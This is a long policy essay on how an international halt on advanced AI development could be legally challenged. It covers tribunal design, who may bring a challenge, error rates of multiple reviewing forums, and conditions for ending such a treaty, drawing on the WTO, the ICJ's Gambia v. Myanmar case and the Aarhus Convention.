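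A state that loses a case at the World Trade Organization can keep the ruling from taking effect by appealing, because the appeals body has no members to hear the case. In December 2022, WTO panels found that national security did not excuse American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States had argued that each state is the sole judge of its own essential security, and an actor that had halted rival AI development would probably say the same about a raid on a rival. The United States appealed the following month, and the rulings have had no legal force.

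Some of the American complaints were genuine, and some other members shared them. But a tribunal under a halt would also make rulings that a great power disliked, so it should not depend on that power's goodwill for its judges. If its judges stayed in office until they were replaced, as judges of the International Court of Justice do, a government that blocked an appointment would only keep the old judge in place. The treaty could also require the loser to obey a ruling during any appeal. The European Union, China and other WTO members set up their own arbitration system for appeals in 2020, but it applies only to members that join, and the United States has not.

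### Proposals for an AI tribunal

Few plans for limiting AI discuss judges at length. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and organised their discussion around building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verification and incentives, but not settling disputes. The treaty they recommend would let a network of national AI safety institutes pause dangerous projects. In a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to reconsider the limit on computing power. Governments could argue about the limit at these meetings, but the review would be political rather than judicial.

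*A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, the campaign group Miotti founded, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least twenty years. It calls for governments to coordinate their response, because of the dangers of one actor imposing a response alone, and for international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between states. ControlAI's summary lists no tribunal among these institutions, but it leaves their detailed design to the full plan. The plan would also give national regulators extensive powers, including to shut down projects and dissolve companies, so the firms and laboratories they regulate would need somewhere to appeal.

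Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's “AI Risk Inquiry” Final Recommendations* suggest that the International Court of Justice could authorise the enforcement of AI limits. The court has no such power now, since it only decides disputes and gives legal advice, but the idea is interesting because judges would review the case before a raid. Police in many countries need a judge's warrant to search a house, and a judge on call can grant one within hours. Similarly, a state that wanted to seize a data centre could show its evidence to a few judges with security clearance, assisted by an engineer. In a true emergency, it could act first and explain afterwards, as the police can.

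*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs and colleagues, 2024) makes the clearest call for a tribunal. It would allow very risky AI only in a joint international laboratory and prohibit the most extreme kinds until adequate safety measures exist. Besides the laboratory, it proposes a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set standards and monitor compliance, and "an adjudication mechanism to settle disputes". Keeping the adjudicators separate from the council would answer Coke's objection to the College of Physicians, but much would still depend on who appointed them and what they could order. In the case of the seized data centre, they would need the power to send in inspectors without the raiding state's consent, and to award compensation if returning the chips was too dangerous.

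## Who may bring a challenge

Standing is the right to bring a challenge before a forum. Most forums decide whether a challenger has standing before they hear any argument about the decision itself. A challenger without standing therefore loses even if the decision was plainly wrong and the forum could send inspectors into a seized data centre.

### Harm, subjection, knowledge and shared interests

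Direct harm is the most common ground for standing. For example, cancer researchers who lost a project and a state that lost a building in a raid could both claim it. Courts favor this ground because people who have suffered a loss know the facts and have a reason to argue hard, and because it limits the number of cases.

A rule that only people specially affected by a decision may challenge it works badly when the decision harms everybody. Under a test that the European Court of Justice set in 1963, a private person who challenges a general European measure must usually show that it affects them differently from everyone else. The test comes from the case of Plaumann, a German clementine importer who lost because anyone could import clementines. In 2021 the court used it to reject a case brought by families from several countries who thought the European Union's climate targets were too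 weak. The court reasoned that climate change affects everyone. The members of the public in the third complaint, who want the halt to end, would lose for the same reason.

Someone may also have standing because a decision binds them, even if it hasn't harmed them yet. A laboratory that never applied for a permit because it expected a refusal would qualify. A forum could also give standing to people with relevant knowledge, such as an engineer who can see that a computing limit rests on a faulty measurement but isn't harmed by the limit. Courts rarely go that far, though many accept written advice from outsiders. A forum may also hear someone acting for an interest that everyone shares. South Africa's constitution lets anyone acting in the public interest go to court over the rights it guarantees, and India's Supreme Court has accepted letters written on behalf of people too poor to sue.

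Pettit's theory most directly supports letting people challenge the decisions that bind them, because a person can be dominated without being harmed. In his theory, knowledge gives nobody a stronger claim to challenge a decision, because people should share control equally, though a challenger will often need an expert's help. He also relies on campaign groups to contest decisions for others. An objection that a decision serves a faction is equally good whoever makes it.

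The halt would bind nearly everyone on Earth, so the theory, if applied literally, would let anybody challenge almost any decision the halting actor made.

### The Gambia's case for the Rohingya

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. Two years later The Gambia, in West Africa, sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice on behalf of the 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. It said Myanmar had broken the Genocide Convention. Myanmar replied that The Gambia had suffered no injury, and that Bangladesh was the state with a real grievance. But Bangladesh had joined the convention with a reservation about taking disputes to the court, so it might have been unable to sue.

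The International Court of Justice rejected Myanmar's objection to standing in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022). Every party to the convention has a common interest in preventing and punishing genocide, so each party owes its duties to all the others. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes partes*, "towards all the parties". Any party may therefore sue over a breach without showing a special interest, and the nationality of the victims does not matter. The other parties had this right even though Bangladesh had been hit harder.

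On 19 November 2026 the International Court of Justice found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic explains in *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, that the judges disagreed mainly about whether the evidence proved genocidal intent. Eleven other states had intervened in the case, according to the cover of the court's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026).

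The court also ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, compensate them, and report within two years on what it has done, according to the *ICJ* page of the IIMM, the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar. Jane Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. A 2001 set of draft rules on state responsibility allowed such requests, but its drafters admitted that this went somewhat beyond existing law. The judges refused The Gambia's request that Myanmar be made to give all Rohingya citizenship.

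The Gambia's victory on standing is complete, although Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair (AFP, *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair*, 2026) and *Repairing a Genocide* (Moffett, 2026) says the real test may only be starting. The victory took seven years, but the court issued a first protective order within about ten weeks.

This kind of standing would help a neighbour too frightened to complain about a raid, because a distant country could bring the case instead. Article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues already allows something like it. "Any Party" may raise a concern, so Brazil could complain about an American raid on a third country. The United States could still veto a finding in the Executive Council, so the draft's weakness here is in the forum rather than the rule on standing.

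The Gambia's route would not help the cancer researchers much. An agency would be the one refusing them, and only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice. A treaty would have to create a tribunal to hear claims against the agency and make the agency owe its duties to every member.

### Governments with no AI industry, or outside the agreement

A country without data centres would rarely qualify on the ground of direct harm, because it has none to lose. But its hospitals may need the cancer model, and its people would die with everybody else if the halting actor let a dangerous project go ahead. Such a country might well challenge a permit as too lax. Pettit's editors can object to a favour for a great power's laboratory as readily as to a refusal, though people tend to imagine challengers as wanting looser rules.

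The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, brought a similar challenge in 2014. Its government sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament, but only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges dismissed those three cases, holding that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued because it had not made its complaint clear enough to the three governments beforehand. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it. A treaty could avoid this problem with a rule that formal notice of a complaint is enough to create a dispute. The first step of Article XI, in which the complaining state notifies the other, could serve as that notice.

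If the right to bring a challenge depends on being bound by the rules, states outside the agreement have the strongest claim. They had no part in writing the rules, and the members would enforce them anyway. Under the draft, an outsider can't refuse the most important duty, since members may take Protective Actions against it too. This weakens the objection that a state shouldn't enjoy a treaty's remedies while refusing its duties because governments would then have less reason to join. As a compromise, the UN Charter lets a state that is not a UN member bring its own dispute to the Security Council if it accepts, for that dispute, the Charter's duties to settle it peacefully. An outsider could similarly get a hearing about a raid if it agreed to admit inspectors and abide by the result.

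### Should only representative states have full standing?

Pettit thinks that what a government can claim depends partly on whether it speaks for the people it rules. His *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010) proposes that peoples who already have non-dominating, representative states should secure freedom from domination among themselves and help other peoples get such states. According to Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016), Pettit counts a state as representative if its people effectively control it. An undemocratic state that is effective and not oppressive may count as representative in a weaker sense. An oppressive or failed state has no claim of its own against outside domination, though its people do. Pettit worries that protecting such a government's independence for its own sake could mean protecting mass murder.

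Dorothea Gädeke, a political philosopher, disagrees. She argues that an outside power that dominates a state, even an oppressive one, also dominates its people, at least in their basic power to decide how they will be governed. She also thinks the good that outsiders do can't excuse this, because domination is a continuing relation of power, and weighing single acts of interference misses what is wrong with it. She concludes that the international order must recognise every state as a member, though it need not ignore oppression inside any of them.

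On the narrow question of who may bring a complaint, Gädeke's conclusion seems right even on Pettit's premises. A tribunal can hear a dictator's complaint about a data centre without shielding him from accountability for how he treats his citizens. If only representative governments could complain, somebody would also have to decide which ones qualified, and a halting actor that made that decision could disqualify its critics. A strict test might exclude China, one of the two founding members of the draft's Council, because it holds no competitive national elections.

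Pettit's concern is a good reason not to make governments the only channel for challenges. People under an oppressive government cannot count on it to bring a challenge for them, and it may be persecuting the researcher who needs help.

Formal standing would not be enough for a weak state either. Pettit proposes a "straight-talk test", which peoples pass when their representatives can deal with one another frankly, without begging or giving orders. A government that expects extra inspections if it complains would fail this test. He suggests that weak states combine against strong ones instead of relying wholly on international bodies, which strong states may influence. The Gambia, for example, had the backing of a 57-member bloc when it sued.

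### What the draft agreement gives researchers

The halt would affect researchers more personally than most people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and think it may be feasible to track a large share of the top researchers. Under Article IX of their proposed agreement, American and Chinese officials could interview people who have worked on restricted topics, and the interviewees' home state could watch for misconduct. The agreement's agency could monitor where these people work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The Article IX on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has an international agency conduct the interviews instead, but extends the monitoring to researchers' "whereabouts".

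Article VIII restricts only research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. It expressly permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member state, sorts restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may do, fund, teach or publish.

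Researchers may ask this division to explain where a boundary lies, or to move it. The cancer team could ask whether training on general scientific text would turn a permitted medical project into a restricted one. The agency may also make exceptions for medical technology, even above the main limit on training. But the officials who set the boundary would decide these requests, and they are free to refuse. The article does not require them to answer by a deadline or give reasons. Either Council member can veto a change, and nobody outside the agency hears appeals.

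Article X bans retaliation against whistleblowers and their families, cancels any contract that would silence them, and offers them asylum. It covers people who report breaches of the agreement or other serious extinction risks, and gives hidden chips, secret data centres and forbidden training as examples. An engineer who revealed that a raid was a pretext could argue that the raid was also a breach. An official who revealed that the agency was refusing harmless medical projects would have a weaker case, since the agency has discretion to refuse. Mistreating a whistleblower breaches the agreement, but only a government can take that breach to the Council, so a whistleblower mistreated by their own government must find another government willing to act.

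Researchers might have more recourse in national courts. Each member would set its own penalties for forbidden research, so a researcher facing punishment might get a trial at home. Like Kadi, the researcher would be challenging the local law that carried out an international body's decision. A judge could consider whether the work fell into a prohibited category but probably could not change the category. Researchers in countries without independent courts would gain nothing.

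### A bomb, a cipher and two American courts

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified reading, interviews and factory tours. After the magazine sent material to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, the government went to court to stop publication. American law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person is a journalist with no access to secrets.

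Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction that March. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom of speech, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The magazine's lawyers could see all the evidence after getting security clearances, but its editors could not. In September a newspaper in the same city printed a letter from an amateur researcher, Charles Hansen, containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. The danger the judge feared did not follow, though one case is little evidence of how often officials exaggerate.

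Scher and colleagues discuss the case because it left open whether the secrecy rule is constitutional. They reasonably infer that a regulator needs authority to make everyday decisions about what is restricted, but the case also supports having a judge. The government could not stop the magazine from publishing, more than briefly, without persuading a court. Under Article VIII, the ban would apply first, and the researcher would then have to find someone to hear a complaint.

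In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had written. The United States then classed strong encryption as a munition, and officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He had to bring the challenge himself, and sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is a form of speech, and in May 1999 an appeals court also sided with him, by two votes to one. The appeals court let him challenge the whole licensing system, and found that it gave officials too much discretion, let them delay indefinitely and gave applicants no access to a court.

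The appeals court then withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. Bernstein's lawsuit was only one cause of the change. Software companies had also lobbied hard for it, and foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere.

The faults the judges found in 1999 are nearly the same as those in Article VIII. A treaty could fix them without loosening any limits by requiring a prompt answer, stating a test for refusal and letting the researcher appeal a refusal to an independent body. The research could remain banned during the hearing, as Morland's article was. If the hearing takes weeks rather than years, this is a sensible rule for dangerous methods, because publication can't be undone.

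### Complaints from the public

The World Bank lends to governments, which use the money to build dams and roads that may flood or displace people who never dealt with the Bank. After an outcry over a dam on India's Narmada river, the Bank's directors created the Inspection Panel in 1993. After raising the matter with the Bank's staff, two or more people may complain directly to the panel if they believe that a project has harmed or will harm them because the Bank broke its own policies. The three panel members serve a single five-year term and may never work for the Bank again, so the prospect of a job there cannot influence them. But the panel needs the directors' approval to investigate, and it can only report its findings to the directors, who decide what to do.

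The panel has received more than 150 complaints since 1994 and has fully investigated a minority of them. Some complaints had large effects. The first concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, which the Bank abandoned in 1995. After villagers in Uganda complained that workers on a road project had sexually abused girls, the Bank cancelled its funding in 2015 and later tightened its rules for contractors. In 2024 it suspended payments to a tourism project in Tanzania after villagers near a national park complained of evictions and violence. Money already spent on harmful work was harder to recover, and villagers could not make the Bank compensate them.

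People who are afraid to complain need somebody else to do it for them. In 1999 the International Campaign for Tibet, based in Washington, complained to the World Bank about a plan to resettle poor farmers on land in western China that Tibetans and Mongols used. The Bank doubted whether a foreign group was entitled to complain. Its directors avoided the question by requesting the investigation themselves, and after a critical report China withdrew its loan request.

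The Aarhus Convention of 1998 obliges European and Central Asian governments to give people environmental information, a say in decisions and access to courts. Any person or organisation may complain to its compliance committee that a government has broken these duties, without having suffered harm or even living in the country. The committee's nine members serve as individuals, not as government delegates. The committee has received about 200 complaints from the public, while governments have complained about one another only a handful of times. If the actor that stopped rival AI development heard complaints only from governments, most of its mistakes would probably go unreported.

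In an Aarhus case about standing, ClientEarth, an environmental law group, complained in 2008 that the clementine test kept environmental groups out of the European Union's courts, and the committee agreed. In 2017 the EU blocked the convention's members from endorsing the finding, though they had endorsed every earlier one. Four years later it changed its law anyway. A group of citizens can now request a review of some EU environmental decisions if 4,000 people from at least five member states support it, with at least 250 from each.

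A similar threshold would suit the third complaint, about whether the halt should end. Requiring a few million signatures from dozens of countries would keep one person from forcing a global review every week. The threshold should be low enough for people in poor countries to reach, and people must be able to sign safely where governments punish dissent.

### The case against wide standing

Firms might capture the process. A chip manufacturer whose market had collapsed could pay a patients' group to challenge every limit in turn. Requiring challengers to name their funders would help, although a challenger motivated by profit may still be right that a decision was bad. A worse problem is that firms would choose the cases, so mistakes that hurt only poor people would go unchallenged. An official who could open cases without waiting for a complaint, as the European Ombudsman can, would partly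 correct this. Capping legal costs would also help. After the Aarhus committee criticised the expense of suing in Britain, the government capped what a losing individual in an environmental case in England and Wales would normally owe the other side at £5,000.

Another objection is that broad access would cause delay, because thousands of cases could overwhelm a tribunal and inspectors might hesitate while a case was pending. The Inspection Panel and the Aarhus committee have together received a few hundred complaints over two or three decades, which suggests that broad access does not necessarily bring too many cases. But neither body can award a permit worth billions, as a tribunal under a halt might, so the comparison is weak. The tribunal would need a quick way to dismiss hopeless claims and combine similar ones, and a decision could stay in force while it was being challenged. Even with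 a low error rate, a tribunal that ruled on many challenges might eventually make a fatal mistake.

Wide standing could also help people extract dangerous knowledge. A team could submit a plan, change one detail after each refusal and resubmit until the pattern of answers revealed which technique the halting actor feared, all without seeing any secret evidence. Public lawsuits can reveal secrets in other ways too. When the American government sued *The Progressive*, it in effect confirmed that Morland's account was close to the truth.

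The most serious objection to letting many people bring challenges is that some would use them to look for training methods. The draft has the same problem, because it invites researchers to ask exactly where the boundaries lie, and any rule precise enough to obey reveals something about the danger. A forum could limit repeated applications from the same team and its associates, hear risky cases in closed session, and let researchers with a suspicious pattern of requests argue only through a cleared advocate. It could do all this without refusing standing to a nurse, a village or a small country, who are unlikely to be looking for training methods.

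The three complaints would fare as follows if each model of standing applied to a halting actor.

| Model of standing | Cancer researchers | Seized data centre | Public that wants the halt to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | May ask for a rule to be clarified or changed, but cannot appeal | Any member state may complain to the Executive Council | Nobody directly, though a member state may recommend an amendment |
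| UN Ombudsperson, for people named in a decision | Yes | Only a person or company named in the seizure order | No |
| The Gambia's case, for duties owed to all parties | Only through a state, and only against another state | Any party to the treaty | Any party, if the treaty includes a duty to end the halt when the danger has passed |
| World Bank Inspection Panel | Yes, if the agency broke its own rules | Local people whom the seizure harmed, but not the state itself | Only people who can show harm from a broken rule |
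| Aarhus committee | Yes, about withheld information or lack of access to a court | Any person or member state, on the same procedural points | Anyone, about whether the public was consulted, but not about whether to end the halt |

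## Keeping a halt in force while it can be challenged

If many people may bring challenges, forums will sometimes decide one wrongly. Most wrong rulings would waste money or delay a cure, but a ruling that mistakenly ended the halt might let somebody build the superintelligence it was meant to prevent, and nobody could appeal after that. A halting actor could reasonably worry about this, since even careful judges make mistakes, but most challenges would not put the whole halt at stake, so the risk doesn't justify refusing all of them.

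### What a wrong ruling would release

The cancer researchers are challenging how the agency applied a rule to them. If a forum wrongly sided with them, one project would go ahead, probably under inspection, and everyone else would remain bound. That project could still be fatal because, as Scher and colleagues admit, nobody knows how large a training run must be before the result is dangerous. A treaty could therefore limit what an appeals office may grant. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. An appeals office might decide alone on runs below that limit and need a second body's agreement to allow larger ones.

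A complaint about procedure is safer still. If the agency gave no reasons for refusing a permit, or the official who refused it had a grudge against the applicants, the forum can order the agency to decide again while the refusal stays in force. A mistaken ruling then wastes a few weeks of work. However, the agency may make the same decision again with better documentation, as the European Commission did when it relisted Kadi.

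A forum would be asked to release everybody only in a challenge to the continuation of the halt, such as a complaint from the public that its reasons no longer hold. Some challengers would try to raise that question in a smaller case. A laboratory might claim a permit on the ground that advanced AI is no longer dangerous, and if it won, every other laboratory could make the same argument. Forums that hear permit cases should therefore have to take the danger as given. Somebody should also keep a running total of exemptions, because a few hundred individually harmless permits could together end the halt without anyone having decided to end it.

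### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, so the most optimistic government decides for everyone. The more countries there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits, even if all of them sincerely want what is best for the world.

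In their model, each decider's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent and each decider has a probability p of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the probability that at least one of N deciders makes the mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the harm equals one standard deviation of the error, p is about 16%, and the probability that at least one of four deciders makes the mistake is about 50%.

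Forums could fall under the same curse. If twenty independent forums could each end the halt, and each had a 2% chance of ending it wrongly while the danger remained, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. The 2% is invented, since nobody knows how often such forums would err, but a small risk grows quickly when any one of many bodies can act alone.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dep't of Homeland Sec. v. New York* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch complained that a judge in any of 94 federal districts could block a policy across the whole country, so the government had to win every case while its opponents had to win only one. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025), the court held that such orders probably exceeded the judges' powers, and that an order should protect only the people who had sued. This is a good rule for permits under a halt, because a mistake in one case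 then affects only that case. But people who cannot afford to sue remain under a rule that a judge may already have found unlawful. Letting similar applicants bring one case together would reduce this problem.

Having more challengers does not create the curse, because a challenger cannot end the halt just by asking. Replying to Bostrom and colleagues, Armstrong (2016) points out that societies often make use of people's errors and biases, for example in adversarial courts, instead of expecting everyone to reason well. A chip manufacturer that has convinced itself the danger is over can usefully argue this before judges who also hear the other side. The risk returns if challengers can bring the same claim repeatedly until some panel accepts it, so a ruling that the danger remains should bind everyone until the next review.

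### Requiring a second body to agree

Suppose instead that a ruling to end the halt took effect only after a second independent body, also with a 2% chance of error, had confirmed it. Each of the twenty forums would then have a 0.04% chance of wrongly ending the halt, and the chance that any of them did would fall from 33% to about 0.8%.

The second body would also reject some sound challenges. If each stage rejected 20% of the sound challenges it heard, the two together would reject 36%. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, worked out this trade-off for firms and bureaucracies. More projects, both good and bad, go ahead when either of two firms can take them up than when two bureaus must both approve them. Which arrangement is better depends on whether approving bad projects or rejecting good ones does more harm.

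The case for two stages is strong when the decision would end the halt, because nobody could reverse a wrongful end, whereas someone whose sound challenge fails can try again at the next review. If each attempt had an independent 36% chance of failing, only about 5% of sound challenges would fail three times in a row. Delay still does harm, especially to people who die waiting for a medicine that better AI might have found. One stage is probably enough for a small permit, because a mistake releases much less and the patients' loss is more immediate.

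The curse also works in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when any one member of a group can block an action, the group will take too few good ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China vetoes. If each independently refused 20% of the changes that ought to go through, together they would block 36% of them. If the Executive Council grew to five members with the same veto and error rate, they would block 67%.

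### When the forums make the same mistake

These figures all assume that each body errs independently. In practice, several forums might rely on the same flawed study or the same few experts. If all twenty forums always erred together, the chance that any of them wrongly ended the halt would fall from 33% to 2%. But a second body that shared the error would confirm it, so the extra stage would add no protection.

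It is more realistic to expect the two bodies to share some errors. If the second body repeated the first one's mistake half the time, the chance of wrongly ending the halt would be about 18%, compared with 0.8% if their errors were independent. A treaty should therefore fund a second body that differs from the first, with its own experts, its own access to the raw evidence and members appointed by someone else. Two panels that used the same AI system to summarise the evidence could share its errors without knowing it.

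Forums can also take one another's decisions into account. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that the unilateralist's curse reaches full strength only if deciders ignore what others' inaction implies. A careful decider would reason that its own choice matters only if everyone else has declined to act, which suggests that it has overlooked something. In the post's example, there are fifteen deciders, each right 75% of the time, and a decider with a favourable impression should act on it only about 15% of the time. On the same assumptions, someone would go ahead with a harmful action about 99% of the time if all fifteen followed their impressions. Careful reasoning would cut that to about 43%, and a majority vote to under 2%. A treaty with several forums should therefore make them sit together and vote before they rule on the halt itself.

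### Whether the restriction stays in force during an appeal

An appeal takes weeks or months, so the treaty has to specify what everyone may do in the meantime. International courts have long been able to order the parties to keep things as they are while a case is pending. *Expanding the Competence to Issue Provisional Measures* finds an early rule of this kind in the 1907 treaty that created a Central American court. A laboratory that is refused permission to train a model should usually have to wait during its appeal, because it can start training later but a leak can't be undone. The halt itself should always stay in force while a forum considers a challenge to its continuation.

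A seized data centre is a harder case because the two sides would disagree about which status quo to preserve. The owner would want to restore the situation before the raid, while the raiding state would want to keep the chips. The forum could have inspectors from other countries seal the chips so that nobody could use or destroy them before the ruling.

Leaving restrictions in force gives the halting actor a reason to delay, since it gets its way for as long as the case lasts. A forum could set a deadline and also allow the harmless parts of a project at once. The cancer team, for instance, could collect and label tissue images while the dispute about training continued. In *Trump v. CASA*, the U.S. Supreme Court asked whether the side seeking temporary relief was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Patients' deaths and a small chance of extinction would both meet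 the second condition, so a forum would also have to compare how large and how likely the harms were.

A ruling to end the halt might also need a waiting period before it took effect, like the three months officials got after Kadi's first victory. During that time, the halting actor could present evidence it had overlooked, and the second body could check the ruling.

### Who has to prove what

In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement, quoted by Scher and colleagues, that called for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift the ban. The public could prolong the ban by withholding its support, but could not end it without scientific consensus.

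Putting the burden there is sensible given the harm a mistake might do, but challengers might have no way to meet it. The halting actor would hold the inspection records and control who could run experiments on powerful systems. People who believed such systems were now controllable might lose their case because the halt had prevented anyone from finding out whether they were right.

Lawyers distinguish the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade the judge, and a treaty could assign them to different parties. At each review, the halting actor would have to publish its evidence that the danger remained, leaving out only what the forum agreed was dangerous to publish. It would also have to let independent researchers run tests in supervised facilities. The challengers would then have to persuade the forum that this evidence no longer justified the halt. In a permit case, the agency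 should have both duties, because it has the case file and a wrong ruling would allow only one project to proceed.

The number of conditions matters as well. Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might require four things:

- a research field with a record, over years, of solving problems in aligning AI with human interests
- settled agreement that its methods work on superintelligence
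- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- a cautious development project that the whole world monitors

They add that leaders may also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power. These are all worthwhile aims, but each added condition gives a sound challenge another way to fail. If assessors wrongly judged each of the four conditions unmet 20% of the time, independently, they would keep the halt in place 59% of the time when it should end.

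### Emergency powers and fixed reviews

Emergency powers should expire unless somebody renews them, as the director-general's emergency limits do in the draft. People then don't have to win a case to end a measure that officials took in a panic and can no longer justify. But officials can renew such measures out of habit, so each renewal should require fresh reasons, and repeated renewals should require the consent of a body that does not use the power itself.

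It would be risky to let the halt itself lapse in the same way. If it ended whenever its members failed to agree on renewal, any one of them could end it by refusing, and the unilateralist's curse would return. Expiry dates do take effect in arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, allowed one extension of up to five years. The two governments agreed to the extension shortly before the treaty was due to end, and the treaty has now expired.

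Parts of a halt also depend on one another. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have historically cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, if the research ban lapsed for two years while the limit on computing stayed the same, developers could do within that limit what had previously taken about nine times as much computing.

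A treaty could require the halting actor to publish, on fixed dates, its reasons for continuing the halt, which would give the public a regular decision to contest. If the actor missed a date or its members deadlocked, the limit on AI development would rise by one small step and stay there until the forum had ruled. A member that wanted the halt to end could cause repeated deadlocks, so the treaty would have to cap the number of automatic increases.

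Scheduled reviews should not be too frequent. If a forum reviewed the halt every year for twenty years, with an independent 2% chance of wrongly ending it each time, it would have a 33% chance of doing so at least once. The risk would be the same if twenty forums each reviewed the halt once and any of them could end it. Reviews every five years would reduce the risk to about 8%, and adding a confirming body with the same independent error rate would reduce it to about 0.16%. But if the danger ended just after a review, people would live under an unnecessary halt for almost five years. The draft's review conferences meet every three years.

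Biologists once ended their own halt through this kind of review. In mid-1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, which set conditions for resuming the work and kept some especially dangerous experiments off limits. Unlike the staff of a halting actor, those scientists had paused their own research and were presumably keen to get back to it.

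### Finke's conditions for relaxing a halt

Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, asks in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* how such a treaty should end. Finke's example is an agreement between NATO's members and China that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, so governments could relax it by raising the cap in steps. Finke surveys nine earlier agreements, including START, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. Several had fixed terms, and most allowed a state to withdraw. None specified what would have to happen for the treaty to end because it had achieved its purpose.

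Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, ranked on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The first is accuracy, meaning that the condition tracks whether the danger has passed, even when people try to manipulate the result. The second is how much freedom the condition leaves each state. The third is verifiability, meaning that governments can tell without argument when the condition has been met. The fourth is precedent, meaning that the condition has worked in earlier treaties. The grades below are Finke's own judgements.

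| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | States' freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
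| Enough progress on safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Progress on safety is the most accurate condition for relaxing the limits, though it is harder to verify than a date. Companies would work to satisfy the letter of any condition, and others might spend money to keep the limits after they were no longer needed. If the condition were an absence of accidents, somebody could even cause an AI accident to keep the limits in place.

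Finke recommends an agreement that ends after five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke bases this on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led two years later to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would instead impose the limits at the start and leave only the conditions for later. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build.

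The plan rightly admits that nobody can yet write good conditions, but its deadline is dangerous. NATO has 32 members, so adding China would make 33 signatories. If an extension needed all of them, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be about a 49% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. Finke suggests that a smaller group of signatories could approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely, and the same rule would be wise for extensions. Scher and colleagues doubt that five years would be long enough to solve alignment, though they think even a pause of that length might reduce the risk substantially.

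Suppose that, in the sixth year, several million people petition to end the halt because they believe researchers have learned to control advanced AI. If governments had agreed on conditions for ending it the year before, the petitioners could argue that those conditions were now met. They would be acting as editors, asking a forum to check how somebody had applied an agreed rule. If they won and a second body agreed, the limit could rise by one step, with tests before the next step. Under Finke's plan, however, the organisation that proposed the conditions would also decide whether they were met, so somebody else would have to hear the petition.

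If the governments had failed to agree and had extended the halt for two years, the petitioners would have no agreed test to cite, but they could still demand the reasons for the extension. If a forum found that the real reason was to protect the signatories' own AI companies, it could order the governments to decide again on proper grounds. The halt would stay in force in the meantime, so even a mistaken ruling would not let dangerous development resume.

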